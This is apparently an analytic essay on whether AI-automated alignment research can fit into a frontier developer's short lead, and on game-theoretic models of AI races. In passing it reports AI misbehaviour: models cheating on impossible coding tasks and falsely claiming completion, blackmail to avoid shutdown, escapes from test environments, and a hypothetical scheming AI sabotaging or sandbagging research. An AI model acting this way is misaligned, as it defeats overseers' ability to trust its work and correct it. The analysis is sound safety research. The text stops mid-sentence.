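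Alignment research includes all three kinds. Researchers can count how often a model flatters its users, and they can run experiments on what happens inside it. Deciding whether the combined results show that a new system is safe is largely conceptual work.

Geoffrey Irving and three colleagues at UK AISI think this last step could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are honest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they describe a chain in which each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely the next is to be scheming. Researchers can't safely test the next system by deploying it where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate.

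Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, that chance is one in five. Copies of one AI share training and blind spots, so their papers are more likely to resemble the second case. A reader commenting on Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) similarly argues that science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes.

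Training can also hide errors. An AI that learns from human ratings unlearns the mistakes reviewers notice and keeps the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Irving and his colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of them, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent. People can still catch most such errors easily, but that may change as the tasks get harder to check.

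The best reply is to automate the checkable research first and use it to make the rest checkable. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging work is easier than producing it. Carlsmith describes experiments that could test how far this is true. A developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reach the same results with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps reviewers find them. If a method works in several such fields, people have some reason to trust it on alignment questions.

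People can also study the AI researcher itself. If they can grade easy and medium problems but not hard ones, they can train the AI on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. Doing well on the medium problems is evidence that it will do well on the hard ones.

Chen and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by choosing failures that have benchmarks, so a score shows whether a fix works. But someone still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and Irving and colleagues consider that judgment one of the hardest to check.

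Carlsmith's plan is convincing as a research program but less so as a three-month project. Existing methods for checking difficult work mostly split a question into smaller ones, and according to Irving and his colleagues, none has a good way to combine the answers when their errors are related. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to grade and made little progress. A leader that began this work on the day it stopped would be relying on its AI to solve the problem in weeks, and would need a way to tell whether the solution was right.

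### When the researcher may not want to succeed

A scheming AI could deliberately put flaws into its research, or hold back good ideas to slow the work. This calls for much stricter checking, since a manager whose reviews catch an employee's honest mistakes may well miss a bug the employee has hidden. Carlsmith notes that scientists have rarely had to judge research amid widespread sabotage, so their good record in ordinary science may not apply.

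Carlsmith replies that the first systems able to do this research may not scheme, since much of it consists of short tasks that don't require an AI with long-term goals of its own. If they do scheme, researchers may be able to detect it and train it away. As a last resort, people could use a scheming system under AI control and check everything it produced. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming in later systems. It would work better for experiments than for theory, because people can check experiments more strictly. A leader that can't trust its AI could therefore use it only for research that the leader knows how to check.

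In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, was less reassuring about training in lectures in November 2026. He says that models that developers penalize for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Cheating to get a high score is different from working toward a hidden long-term goal, but it also makes test results harder to trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to become less reliable. He wrote in a September essay that companies may have to slow down when they can no longer show that their systems are safe (reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*,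 2026).

Even if the leader's AI is honest, finding that out takes time. If AI makes alignment research 8.5 times as fast, a three-month lead has room for about 25 months of ordinary work. But if the leader spends the first two months establishing that it can trust the system, and research goes at the old pace until then, it does only 10.5 months of ordinary work: two in the first two months and 8.5 in the last. A leader that settled the question before it stopped advancing capabilities would keep the other 15 months.

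### Steps that have to come in order

Adding researchers speeds up a project only if they can work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding engineers, however many, won't make the factory twice as productive in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar limits, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work.

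Alignment may depend on sequential work more than most fields do if it still lacks the right concepts. In a toy model discussed among AI safety researchers, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work. To finish one of these pieces within three months, an AI would have to work through the same steps 100 times as fast as a person, and extra copies would not help. The numbers are invented, but they show why a large amount of AI labor doesn't guarantee that any particular result arrives in time.

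AI systems do have advantages that human teams lack. They can think faster, so they can finish a chain of reasoning sooner even without dividing the work. New copies start out knowing everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. They can also start later steps of an argument before settling earlier ones. If an argument has three steps, each with five plausible answers, a human team would settle the first step before starting the second, but AI systems could work through all 125 combinations at once and discard most of them later. This works only if the right answer to each step is among the five, so it doesn't help when a field needs an idea that nobody has had.

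Trammell also warns that copies of one model think too much alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to train more varied teams. More variety would make it less likely that every model overlooks the same idea or that ten papers share one mistake.

Having to do research steps in order also slows the follower. It has to wait for its own training runs, and Trammell's argument was originally about limits on how fast AI can improve AI. This hurts the leader's position only to the extent that alignment research requires longer sequences of dependent steps than capability research, which is plausible for theory but doubtful for experiments.

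### A follower with the same kind of AI

The 25 months assume that the follower keeps its old pace. If AI makes the follower's research k times as fast, a lead of L months of ordinary progress lasts only L/k months once the leader stops. If AI also makes the leader's alignment research m times as fast, the leader can do

L × m/k

months of ordinary alignment work before then. With L = 3, m = 8.5 and k = 5, that is about 5 months of work instead of 25.

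| Speed-up of alignment work (m) | Speed-up of the follower (k) | Time until the follower catches up | Ordinary alignment work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 | 3 months | 25 months |
| 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 weeks | 13 months |
| 8.5 | 5 | 18 days | 5 months |
| 5 | 5 | 18 days | 3 months |
| 5 | 8.5 | 11 days | 1.8 months |

When the two speed-ups are equal, AI doesn't increase the amount of alignment work that fits into a lead, and people have less time to read the results and make decisions. In the third row, the tenth of the work that AI can't speed up takes about 15 of the 18 days.

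The example with m = 8.5 and k = 5 also favors the leader. If AI does its share of both kinds of research 50 times as fast, these figures imply that it can take over more than 90 percent of alignment work but only 82 percent of capability work. A comment in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives a reason to expect AI to take over a larger share of capability work than of alignment work. Developers can ultimately measure capability by things like revenue and recover from failed attempts, while alignment ultimately has to be judged by people, who may be wrong. If so, the last row is closer to the truth, and a three-month lead would give the leader the equivalent of less than two months of ordinary alignment work.

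Carlsmith gives some reasons to think that alignment research can keep up with capability research. Many alignment experiments need less computing power than capability experiments. AI systems that cheat or flatter their supervisors also spoil capability research, so companies have a commercial motive to fix this. But he warns that help from commercial work could come late in the takeoff, because companies may have crude but effective measures of capability long before anyone can grade harder research. He adds that an alignment team that has approved a dangerous system may not be able to try again, whereas a capability team can repeat an experiment in which its AI cheated.

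The best reply to the calculation is that a follower three months behind may not have such AI yet. If it gets the speed-up only once it reaches the leader's level, it moves at the ordinary pace throughout the stop (k stays at 1), and the leader gets the full 25 months' worth of work done. The speed-up will more likely arrive gradually. If the follower closes the first half of the gap at twice the ordinary pace and the second half at five times, it catches up in a little over a month, and the leader gets about nine months' worth of work done.

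The formula also assumes that the three months measure a difference in capability, such as 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If they are instead an estimate of the calendar time the follower will need to catch up, and that estimate allows for the follower's use of AI, it already includes the division by k.

A leader can lower k by not renting out its newest system, though it would lose some revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have systems of similar strength, so a short pause by either one would probably be worth not much more than the same amount of time spent on ordinary alignment work, unless alignment turns out to be easier to automate than capabilities research. The ratio of m to k could be higher against a Chinese follower with fewer chips.

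### What optimists and pessimists think is left to do

Leike is optimistic because of what happened in 2025. Early that year he was nervous because heavy reinforcement learning was producing models that lied and cheated, and he wrote an internal memo about it at Anthropic. By the end of the year, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did much better in automated audits than those from the spring. In Anthropic's models, fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one kind of failure, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

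He doesn't claim that this solves the problem for superintelligence. Researchers can still read and understand what today's models do, which he calls alignment "on easy mode", and he claims people will also be able to read the work of the human-level AI researcher he wants to build. He expects to get there from present models through a series of small improvements, with time to adjust the safeguards at each one. If the AI lacks good taste in research questions, it can try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results until people have confidence in them. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety, because the risk depends strongly on how hard people try.

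MIRI's researchers think people don't understand AI well enough for this kind of effort to be enough. Aaron Scher told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that superintelligence built "with our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). If that is right, doing the same kind of research faster would help little. An AI with human-level research ability would also face the same difficulty as people, since it would have to recognize a correct theory before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

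Irving's view falls between these positions. He thinks the companies' mixture of methods could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will. He expects conditions to change sharply once models outperform the people supervising them, and all existing evidence comes from before that point. A chatbot he worked on at DeepMind had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. People could read the poems and correct the training, which they might not be able to do with a system much smarter than themselves.

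This is why Irving wants more theory, and he has left UK AISI to found a nonprofit devoted partly to it. Mathematics and small, simplified experiments can model a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises without anyone building a superintelligence. A proof that some training method must fail would also be useful, because companies could then drop that method. He expects AI to help a great deal, because it can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Such theory would be easier to grade than most conceptual work, although people would still have to decide whether the mathematics describes real systems.

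Both Leike and Irving expect methods to run into trouble when people can no longer follow what AI systems are doing. Leike expects to have a trustworthy AI researcher by then, but Irving isn't confident that people will know whether they have one. The 2026 reports that models had escaped from test environments and broken into real companies give some support to Irving's caution. Leike wrote in January, before those reports.

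### What a leader can prepare

The most useful preparation is work that AI can't speed up or that people have to do before they can trust AI. In the example with a follower five times as fast, suppose the leader has already finished half of the slow tenth of its alignment work. The 18 days then yield almost nine months of ordinary work instead of five.

Much of this is learning how to check AI research. Irving and his colleagues propose having experts in a field judge answers that non-experts can't, then measuring which methods bring the non-experts' judgments closest to the experts'. They also propose that one group of AI systems hide errors in a collection of papers while people and a second group of AI systems try to find them. A developer that has run this exercise knows which kinds of error its reviewers miss. It can run the exercise with weaker models years before a stop, but would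 have to repeat it with the system it means to use.

Developers could also train AI systems to condense a large body of research into a few new results that carry most of its information. They would score the condensed version by how well a separate AI could predict the original papers' conclusions from it alone. People with 18 days to read could then study a handful of condensed papers instead of thousands of originals. They would also have fewer results to combine, and so fewer hidden connections between the results' errors.

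Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to rate what it produces. Developers have to gather both, and build software that lets AI systems do this research well, instead of hoping that skill in other fields will carry over. They also have to reserve chips and staff. A leader that left all this until the stop could use up a short lead before its AI was doing useful work.

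Theory that may need long chains of reasoning should start as early as possible, because it gains the most from years of calendar time and the least from a sudden supply of AI labor at the end. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads, is working on one example, a theoretical plan for the case where today's methods fail completely.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and management they need to stop later, when it matters most. For a developer with a short lead, each month of slowing down uses up part of that lead. Slowing down is worthwhile if it saves more time during the later stop than it takes from the lead, as it would for a company that would otherwise spend the first weeks of the stop deciding which test results count as proof of trustworthiness.

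### Signs that the speed-up is real

A simple measure of how much AI tools help is the share of staff a research manager would give up to keep them. Leike reports an informal poll from around November 2025 in which alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent. If a manager would give up 25 percent, three-quarters of the team with AI is worth as much as the whole team without it, so AI makes each person about 1.3 times as productive. At 10 percent, the multiplier is 1.1. Newer models are much better, so managers would probably give up more today, but a multiplier of 8.5 would correspond to giving up 88 percent. Asking managers of capability research the same question would give a rough value for k on the same scale.

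A stronger test would use completed research that isn't in the AI's training data. Irving and his colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of such a project and comparing what they do next with what the human team did. Some of the projects should be ones where the team had to decide what to measure, because agents have so far done much better when someone gave them a score to raise. If agents reached the same conclusions in a tenth of the time across many projects, a multiplier of about ten would be credible for that kind of work.

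Trammell proposes an experiment that would show how much research depends on doing steps in order. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how far each group gets in a fixed period. Researchers could run the same test on an alignment problem. If a thousand agents achieve hardly more in a week than fifty do, a leader can't make up for a short lead by running more copies. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether they let additional agents contribute more.

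Faster research helps little if the results are wrong, so developers would also have to track how often reviewers find planted errors as the AI that hides them gets better. If that rate fell, the useful speed-up would be smaller than the increase in research output. It would be encouraging if methods found by automated researchers kept working in the next, more capable model without repairs.

Finally, a developer could have its AI researchers and their human reviewers assign probabilities to how each new model will behave before anyone tests it. If the events they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time over several model generations, people have reason to trust their judgment on similar questions. Such a record could not cover a model that hid its behavior in every test, so a leader would still have to rule that out by other means.

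## Do race models show that a larger lead raises investment in safety?

In most of the examples so far, the leader chooses how long to stop while the follower keeps to a fixed plan. A real follower also makes choices, and it may cut its precautions when it sees a chance to win. Race models use game theory to represent both sides' choices together. The solution is usually an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

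In the best-known model, a larger lead makes the leader safer. In later models, this can fail because a follower may take risks when it is behind, or because a leader may benefit so much from being ahead that it would rather keep its lead than use it for safety work.

### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and most later models start from it.

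Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's choice of safety level affects the risk of disaster, because no other team's AI is used.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

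Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. Complete safety costs one unit of score, so D measures the lead in units of what complete safety would cost. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, and its expected payoff is then also about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower stays out as long as

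s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 30 percent of full precautions, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it takes 60 percent. If the leader took 80 percent, the follower could win by taking just under 50 percent. The follower would prefer to do so, because its payoff would be just under 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it let the leader win.

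A given lead allows more safety against a less hostile rival. At full enmity, the leader gives up its whole lead for safety and finishes level with a follower that takes no precautions. At half that enmity, it can give up twice its lead, because the follower would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win with a dangerous system.

To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. For two teams with full enmity and μ of at least 1, their result simplifies to

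risk = 1/μ − 1/(3μ²).

The risk is about 42 percent when μ is 2 and about 23 percent when μ is 4. A wider range lowers the risk mostly by making close races rarer. The chance that the leader is less than one unit ahead, and so chooses less than complete safety, falls from 75 to 44 percent. In those close races, the average risk falls only from 56 to 52 percent.

Adding competitors has the opposite effect, because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams alone. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent when μ is 2, and from 23 to 45 percent when μ is 4.

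### Information about rivals, and luck

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. The table applies their formulas to two teams with full enmity.

| Range of capabilities (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

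When μ is 4 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by only a quarter of a point. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by one point in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Cutting safety isn't worth it, so both teams take full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners. The stronger team wins, so the risk of disaster is high only if both teams are weak. If everyone knows both capabilities, the risk is high when the teams are close in capability, which is more likely than both being weak when the range is wide. The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when enmity is lower. With an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everyone knows both.

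This complicates the case for having an outside evaluator tell the leader how close its follower is. In the earlier example, the follower moved at a steady pace whatever it learned, so this information could only help the leader. In this model, a leader that learns the race is close gives up precautions it would otherwise have taken.

The result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Two states still choose between safety and performance, but a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that scores 0.3 higher wins 65 percent of the time when decisiveness is 2 and 95 percent when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the original,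 in which the higher score always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut their precautions drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of less competition only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, the race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

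To illustrate the benefit of learning that a rival is far behind, the paper cites Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Allied project didn't slow down when the Allies learned how far behind Germany was. The model leaves out the momentum of a large project, since each state chooses its precautions only once.

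Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. They find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more relative to the winner's. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, and it depends more on its rival's. A careful AI company is in this situation if its competitor keeps developing dangerous systems after losing the race.

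### Followers who gamble

In the original model, when capabilities are known, the leader always wins and people end up using its system. Even so, the threat that the follower might cut corners limits the leader's precautions. In other models, the follower can take a risk and win.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Learning depends partly on luck, so a follower can catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a version of it. A more capable version improves the state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster for both sides. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is very weak, the follower doesn't take that risk unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it takes the risk even while behind, because it has no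 other way to win. In that case, the risk of disaster falls if the follower catches up.

A hostile follower may therefore be most dangerous when it is moderately far behind and can still win, but only by neglecting safety. Widening a small lead to a moderate one could increase the danger, even if a much larger lead would make the follower give up.

In the same model, when a leader shares research that makes a technology safer, the follower may deploy a powerful version it had previously considered too risky. This offsets some of the safety gain and in some cases raises the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a problem when enmity is high, since hostile states are already willing to deploy risky versions.

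A follower's reaction also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. Two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. A country that pauses makes its system completely safe but gives up 0.15 units of capability. It can still win if its lead is large enough or it is lucky.

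The choice depends on the lead, the advantage of winning, how uncertain the outcome is, and C, which measures how bad losing control of the system would be. A safe win is worth 1 and, in the most hostile version, a safe loss is worth 0, so C = 4 means that losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good. The table applies the model's formulas to that version, with low uncertainty.

| Lead | Leader pauses against a racing follower if C is at least | Follower joins a leader's pause if C is at least | Chance of catastrophe if only the leader pauses |
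|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 0.3 | any cost | 3.9 | 3% |

A larger lead makes the leader much more willing to pause, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. It also makes the follower less willing, because a pause would probably leave the follower permanently behind. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent regardless of the size of the lead. If only the leader pauses, the risk is 15 percent multiplied by the chance that the follower overtakes it.

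A small lead can be worse than none. Suppose both countries think that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 2). When they are level, each is willing to pause if the other does, so a deal is possible. If one is 0.1 ahead, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader prefers to race against it, so the risk is 15 percent. If the lead is 0.2, the leader pauses even though the follower races, and the risk falls to 6 percent. If C is 5, a lead of 0.1 is enough for the leader to pause first and the follower to join it.

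Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as evidence. But none of this shows whether governments put the cost at 2 or at 5. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and the 15 percent is an assumption based loosely on surveys of researchers. Each country in the model makes only one choice, so the model can't show how long a pause should last.

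Whether a lead is large enough to allow for safety work also depends on how much of the race remains. In Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), competitors need a certain number of development steps to reach supremacy in a field of AI. Those who follow safety procedures pay for them and move at speed 1, while those who ignore them move faster. If the unsafe competitors move at speed 1.25, a safe leader needs a head start of more than a fifth of the race to finish first, which is more than two steps in a race of ten and more than 20 in a race of a hundred. A lead that is comfortable near the end of a race may therefore be far too small at the beginning. Only the unsafe competitor bears the risk in this model, so the model fits a failed product better than a takeover by misaligned AI.

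People may also cut corners for less calculated reasons, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites fear of falling behind as one of them.

A leader might instead offer the follower benefits for not gambling. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, so a longer lead can make such a deal impossible.

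### Companies that can react to each other

In most of these models, each competitor chooses its precautions once, but AI companies can change course many times and watch each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, slower than full speed. There is no risk until the more advanced company passes the threshold, after which both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

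The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to pass the threshold, how fast safety advances and how much profits depend on capability. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean that both companies keep to the threshold. If the danger is low, the companies race and can't sustain pacing. If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium, but both racing regardless is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be an equilibrium.

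In one of their examples of the middle case, safety advances at half of full speed, and the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, on a scale where a company at full speed gains 1 unit of capability per unit of time. If the leader slows to the threshold's pace and the follower also slows after catching up, the leader's future profits are worth 0.370 on the model's scale. They are worth 0.345 if the leader races throughout, and 0.340 if it slows but the follower keeps racing after catching up, which forces the leader to race again.

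Even with the same lead and the same danger, a leader should therefore slow down or race depending on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. An agreement about that later stage could make a leader willing to slow down and use up its lead.

A larger lead can also make this leader less willing to slow down. While the follower catches up, the leader gradually loses the extra profit from being ahead, and with a larger lead the loss goes on for longer. If the danger in the example is the same at any distance above the threshold, the formulas imply that a leader less than about 0.29 units ahead slows down, while one further ahead races forever, even if it expects the follower to cooperate later.

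This result is the reverse of the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that paper, a team cares only about winning and about the system being safe, so it loses nothing by winning narrowly, whereas a company that earns money from its lead every day could lose income if the lead shrinks. The reversal applies only to the middle range of danger. At higher levels of danger, a leader at the threshold slows down no matter how far ahead it is.

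If the leader is already past the threshold, its existing systems remain dangerous while it waits. It may still pause until safety catches up if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise it keeps racing, because it would give up too much growth by waiting and still be exposed to disaster for a long time.

Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide new models for a fixed time before release, so a company that breaks a pacing agreement can race ahead in secret. Pacing fails however short this delay is when the danger is low, and can survive any delay when the danger is high. In between, pacing can survive only delays up to some maximum. With the same profits and safety progress as in the example, and a danger that doesn't grow with distance, that maximum is 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9 per unit of time, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6.

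Knowing more about a rival's progress therefore helps in this model, whereas it often hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can also respond later if the other breaks their agreement, and it can do so sooner if it can see the other's hidden AI models. The newer model is the better guide to companies that agree to slow down together, but the older one still describes a final sprint in which a competitor has no time to react.

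Neither company in the model can affect how fast safety research advances, so the model shows when a leader would wait for that research to catch up, but not whether the leader would use its staff and computing power to speed it up.

### How strong the pressure to race is

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds companies up. In the model, three equally advanced companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research and devote another 5 percent to safety. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower takeoff is usually safer.

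Gan takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, which describes a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. He compares a race, in which each of three companies chooses what is best for itself, with a common rule, under which all three follow the single research share that is best for the group.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
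|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

He compares the situations by how much a further month of delay must improve safety before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the month must lower the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the takeoff, by only 0.25 percent. In the race, the month must lower it by 8.3 percent. About 0.25 points of that come from impatience for future profits, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the risk it creates, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

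Competition therefore matters most for the last bit of speed, but its share of the total risk is less clear because it depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing competition first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the risk it creates, removing competition eliminates only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

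One company that slows down alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only a little over a quarter as much as the common rule would. If it cuts its research to the rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

Requiring more safety work has a limited effect for a similar reason. If all three companies must use 25 percent of their computing power for safety, close to what the AI Futures Project has suggested, they also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

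Gan's companies start level, so he doesn't test whether a larger lead makes a company more careful. He does assume a formula for how much a head start is worth. Under it, a company that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins the prize 55 percent of the time, and one that arrives three months before them wins about 39 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive at once. In the terms Emery-Xu and colleagues use, this race is not very decisive, which would make it safer for competitors to know one another's position. But Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, rather than estimating it from actual competition between AI companies.

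In this model, the companies race because each hopes to get ahead. If they all published their capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### Why the models don't give a number of months

Together, the models support the claim that a larger lead raises the leader's investment in safety if the leader mainly wants to win safely and the follower can't gain by gambling. The claim is weaker if the lead is itself profitable. Total risk may also not fall when the leader is more careful, because a follower may take more risks when it is further behind. The case that closer races are more dangerous is strong when the gap is very small and enmity is high, where *Racing to the Precipice* predicts almost no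 precautions. Even then, two evenly matched rivals may be able to agree on a pause that a slightly weaker follower would refuse, as in Roussel and colleagues' example.

Converting these results into months requires knowing how long complete safety would take. Nobody knows this, and MIRI's researchers doubt that any amount of time would be enough. *Racing to the Precipice* defines the size of a lead as the lead in months divided by the months that complete safety would take. If complete safety takes three months, a leader three months ahead can do all of the safety work. If it takes a year, the same leader can do 25 percent at full enmity, and if it takes ten years, 2.5 percent. With half the enmity, the last two figures double.

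The model also assumes that each month of safety work removes the same amount of risk. Bostrom expects safety work to achieve much more in the first months after AGI than in later ones, and Lifland's estimates also suggest large early gains. If they are right, a short lead reduces risk more than the formula implies. For example, if the first tenth of the work removed half the risk, a leader in a close race would be far less dangerous.

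The units in Fudenberg and Koh's example are even harder to interpret. The leader stops being willing to slow down once it is more than 0.29 units of time ahead, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit. If real companies discount at 30 percent a year, one unit is ten years and the threshold is almost three years. If they discount at 10 percent a year, the threshold is almost nine years. The example shows that such a threshold can exist, but we can't use it to reliably estimate where the threshold would be for OpenAI or Anthropic.

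Gan gives results in months, but they depend on the takeoff length he put in. The 18-month takeoff and its 75 percent risk are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he assumed the 50 percent research share. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months instead of 69. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no value of a head start would lead racing companies to choose the 50 percent share, so the method doesn't work for the fast takeoffs that worry many forecasters most.

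His 69 months is also the length of the takeoff if every company obeyed the rule, and a single company's lead couldn't provide that much time. A better estimate for a single leader would need a model in which one company starts ahead, chooses how much of its lead to spend, and can use that time to speed up safety research. In Gan's model no company has a lead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's the companies can't influence safety research. Even a model with both features would need measurements of how much risk a month of alignment work removes and how a follower reacts when the leader stops.

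## Do those who are ahead in fact spend their lead on safety?

A race model can show when a leader would gain from being careful, but not whether real leaders behave that way. The direct evidence is a laboratory game and a few decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly from 2026.

### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran with pairs of paid volunteers. Each player managed a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players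 split the prize.

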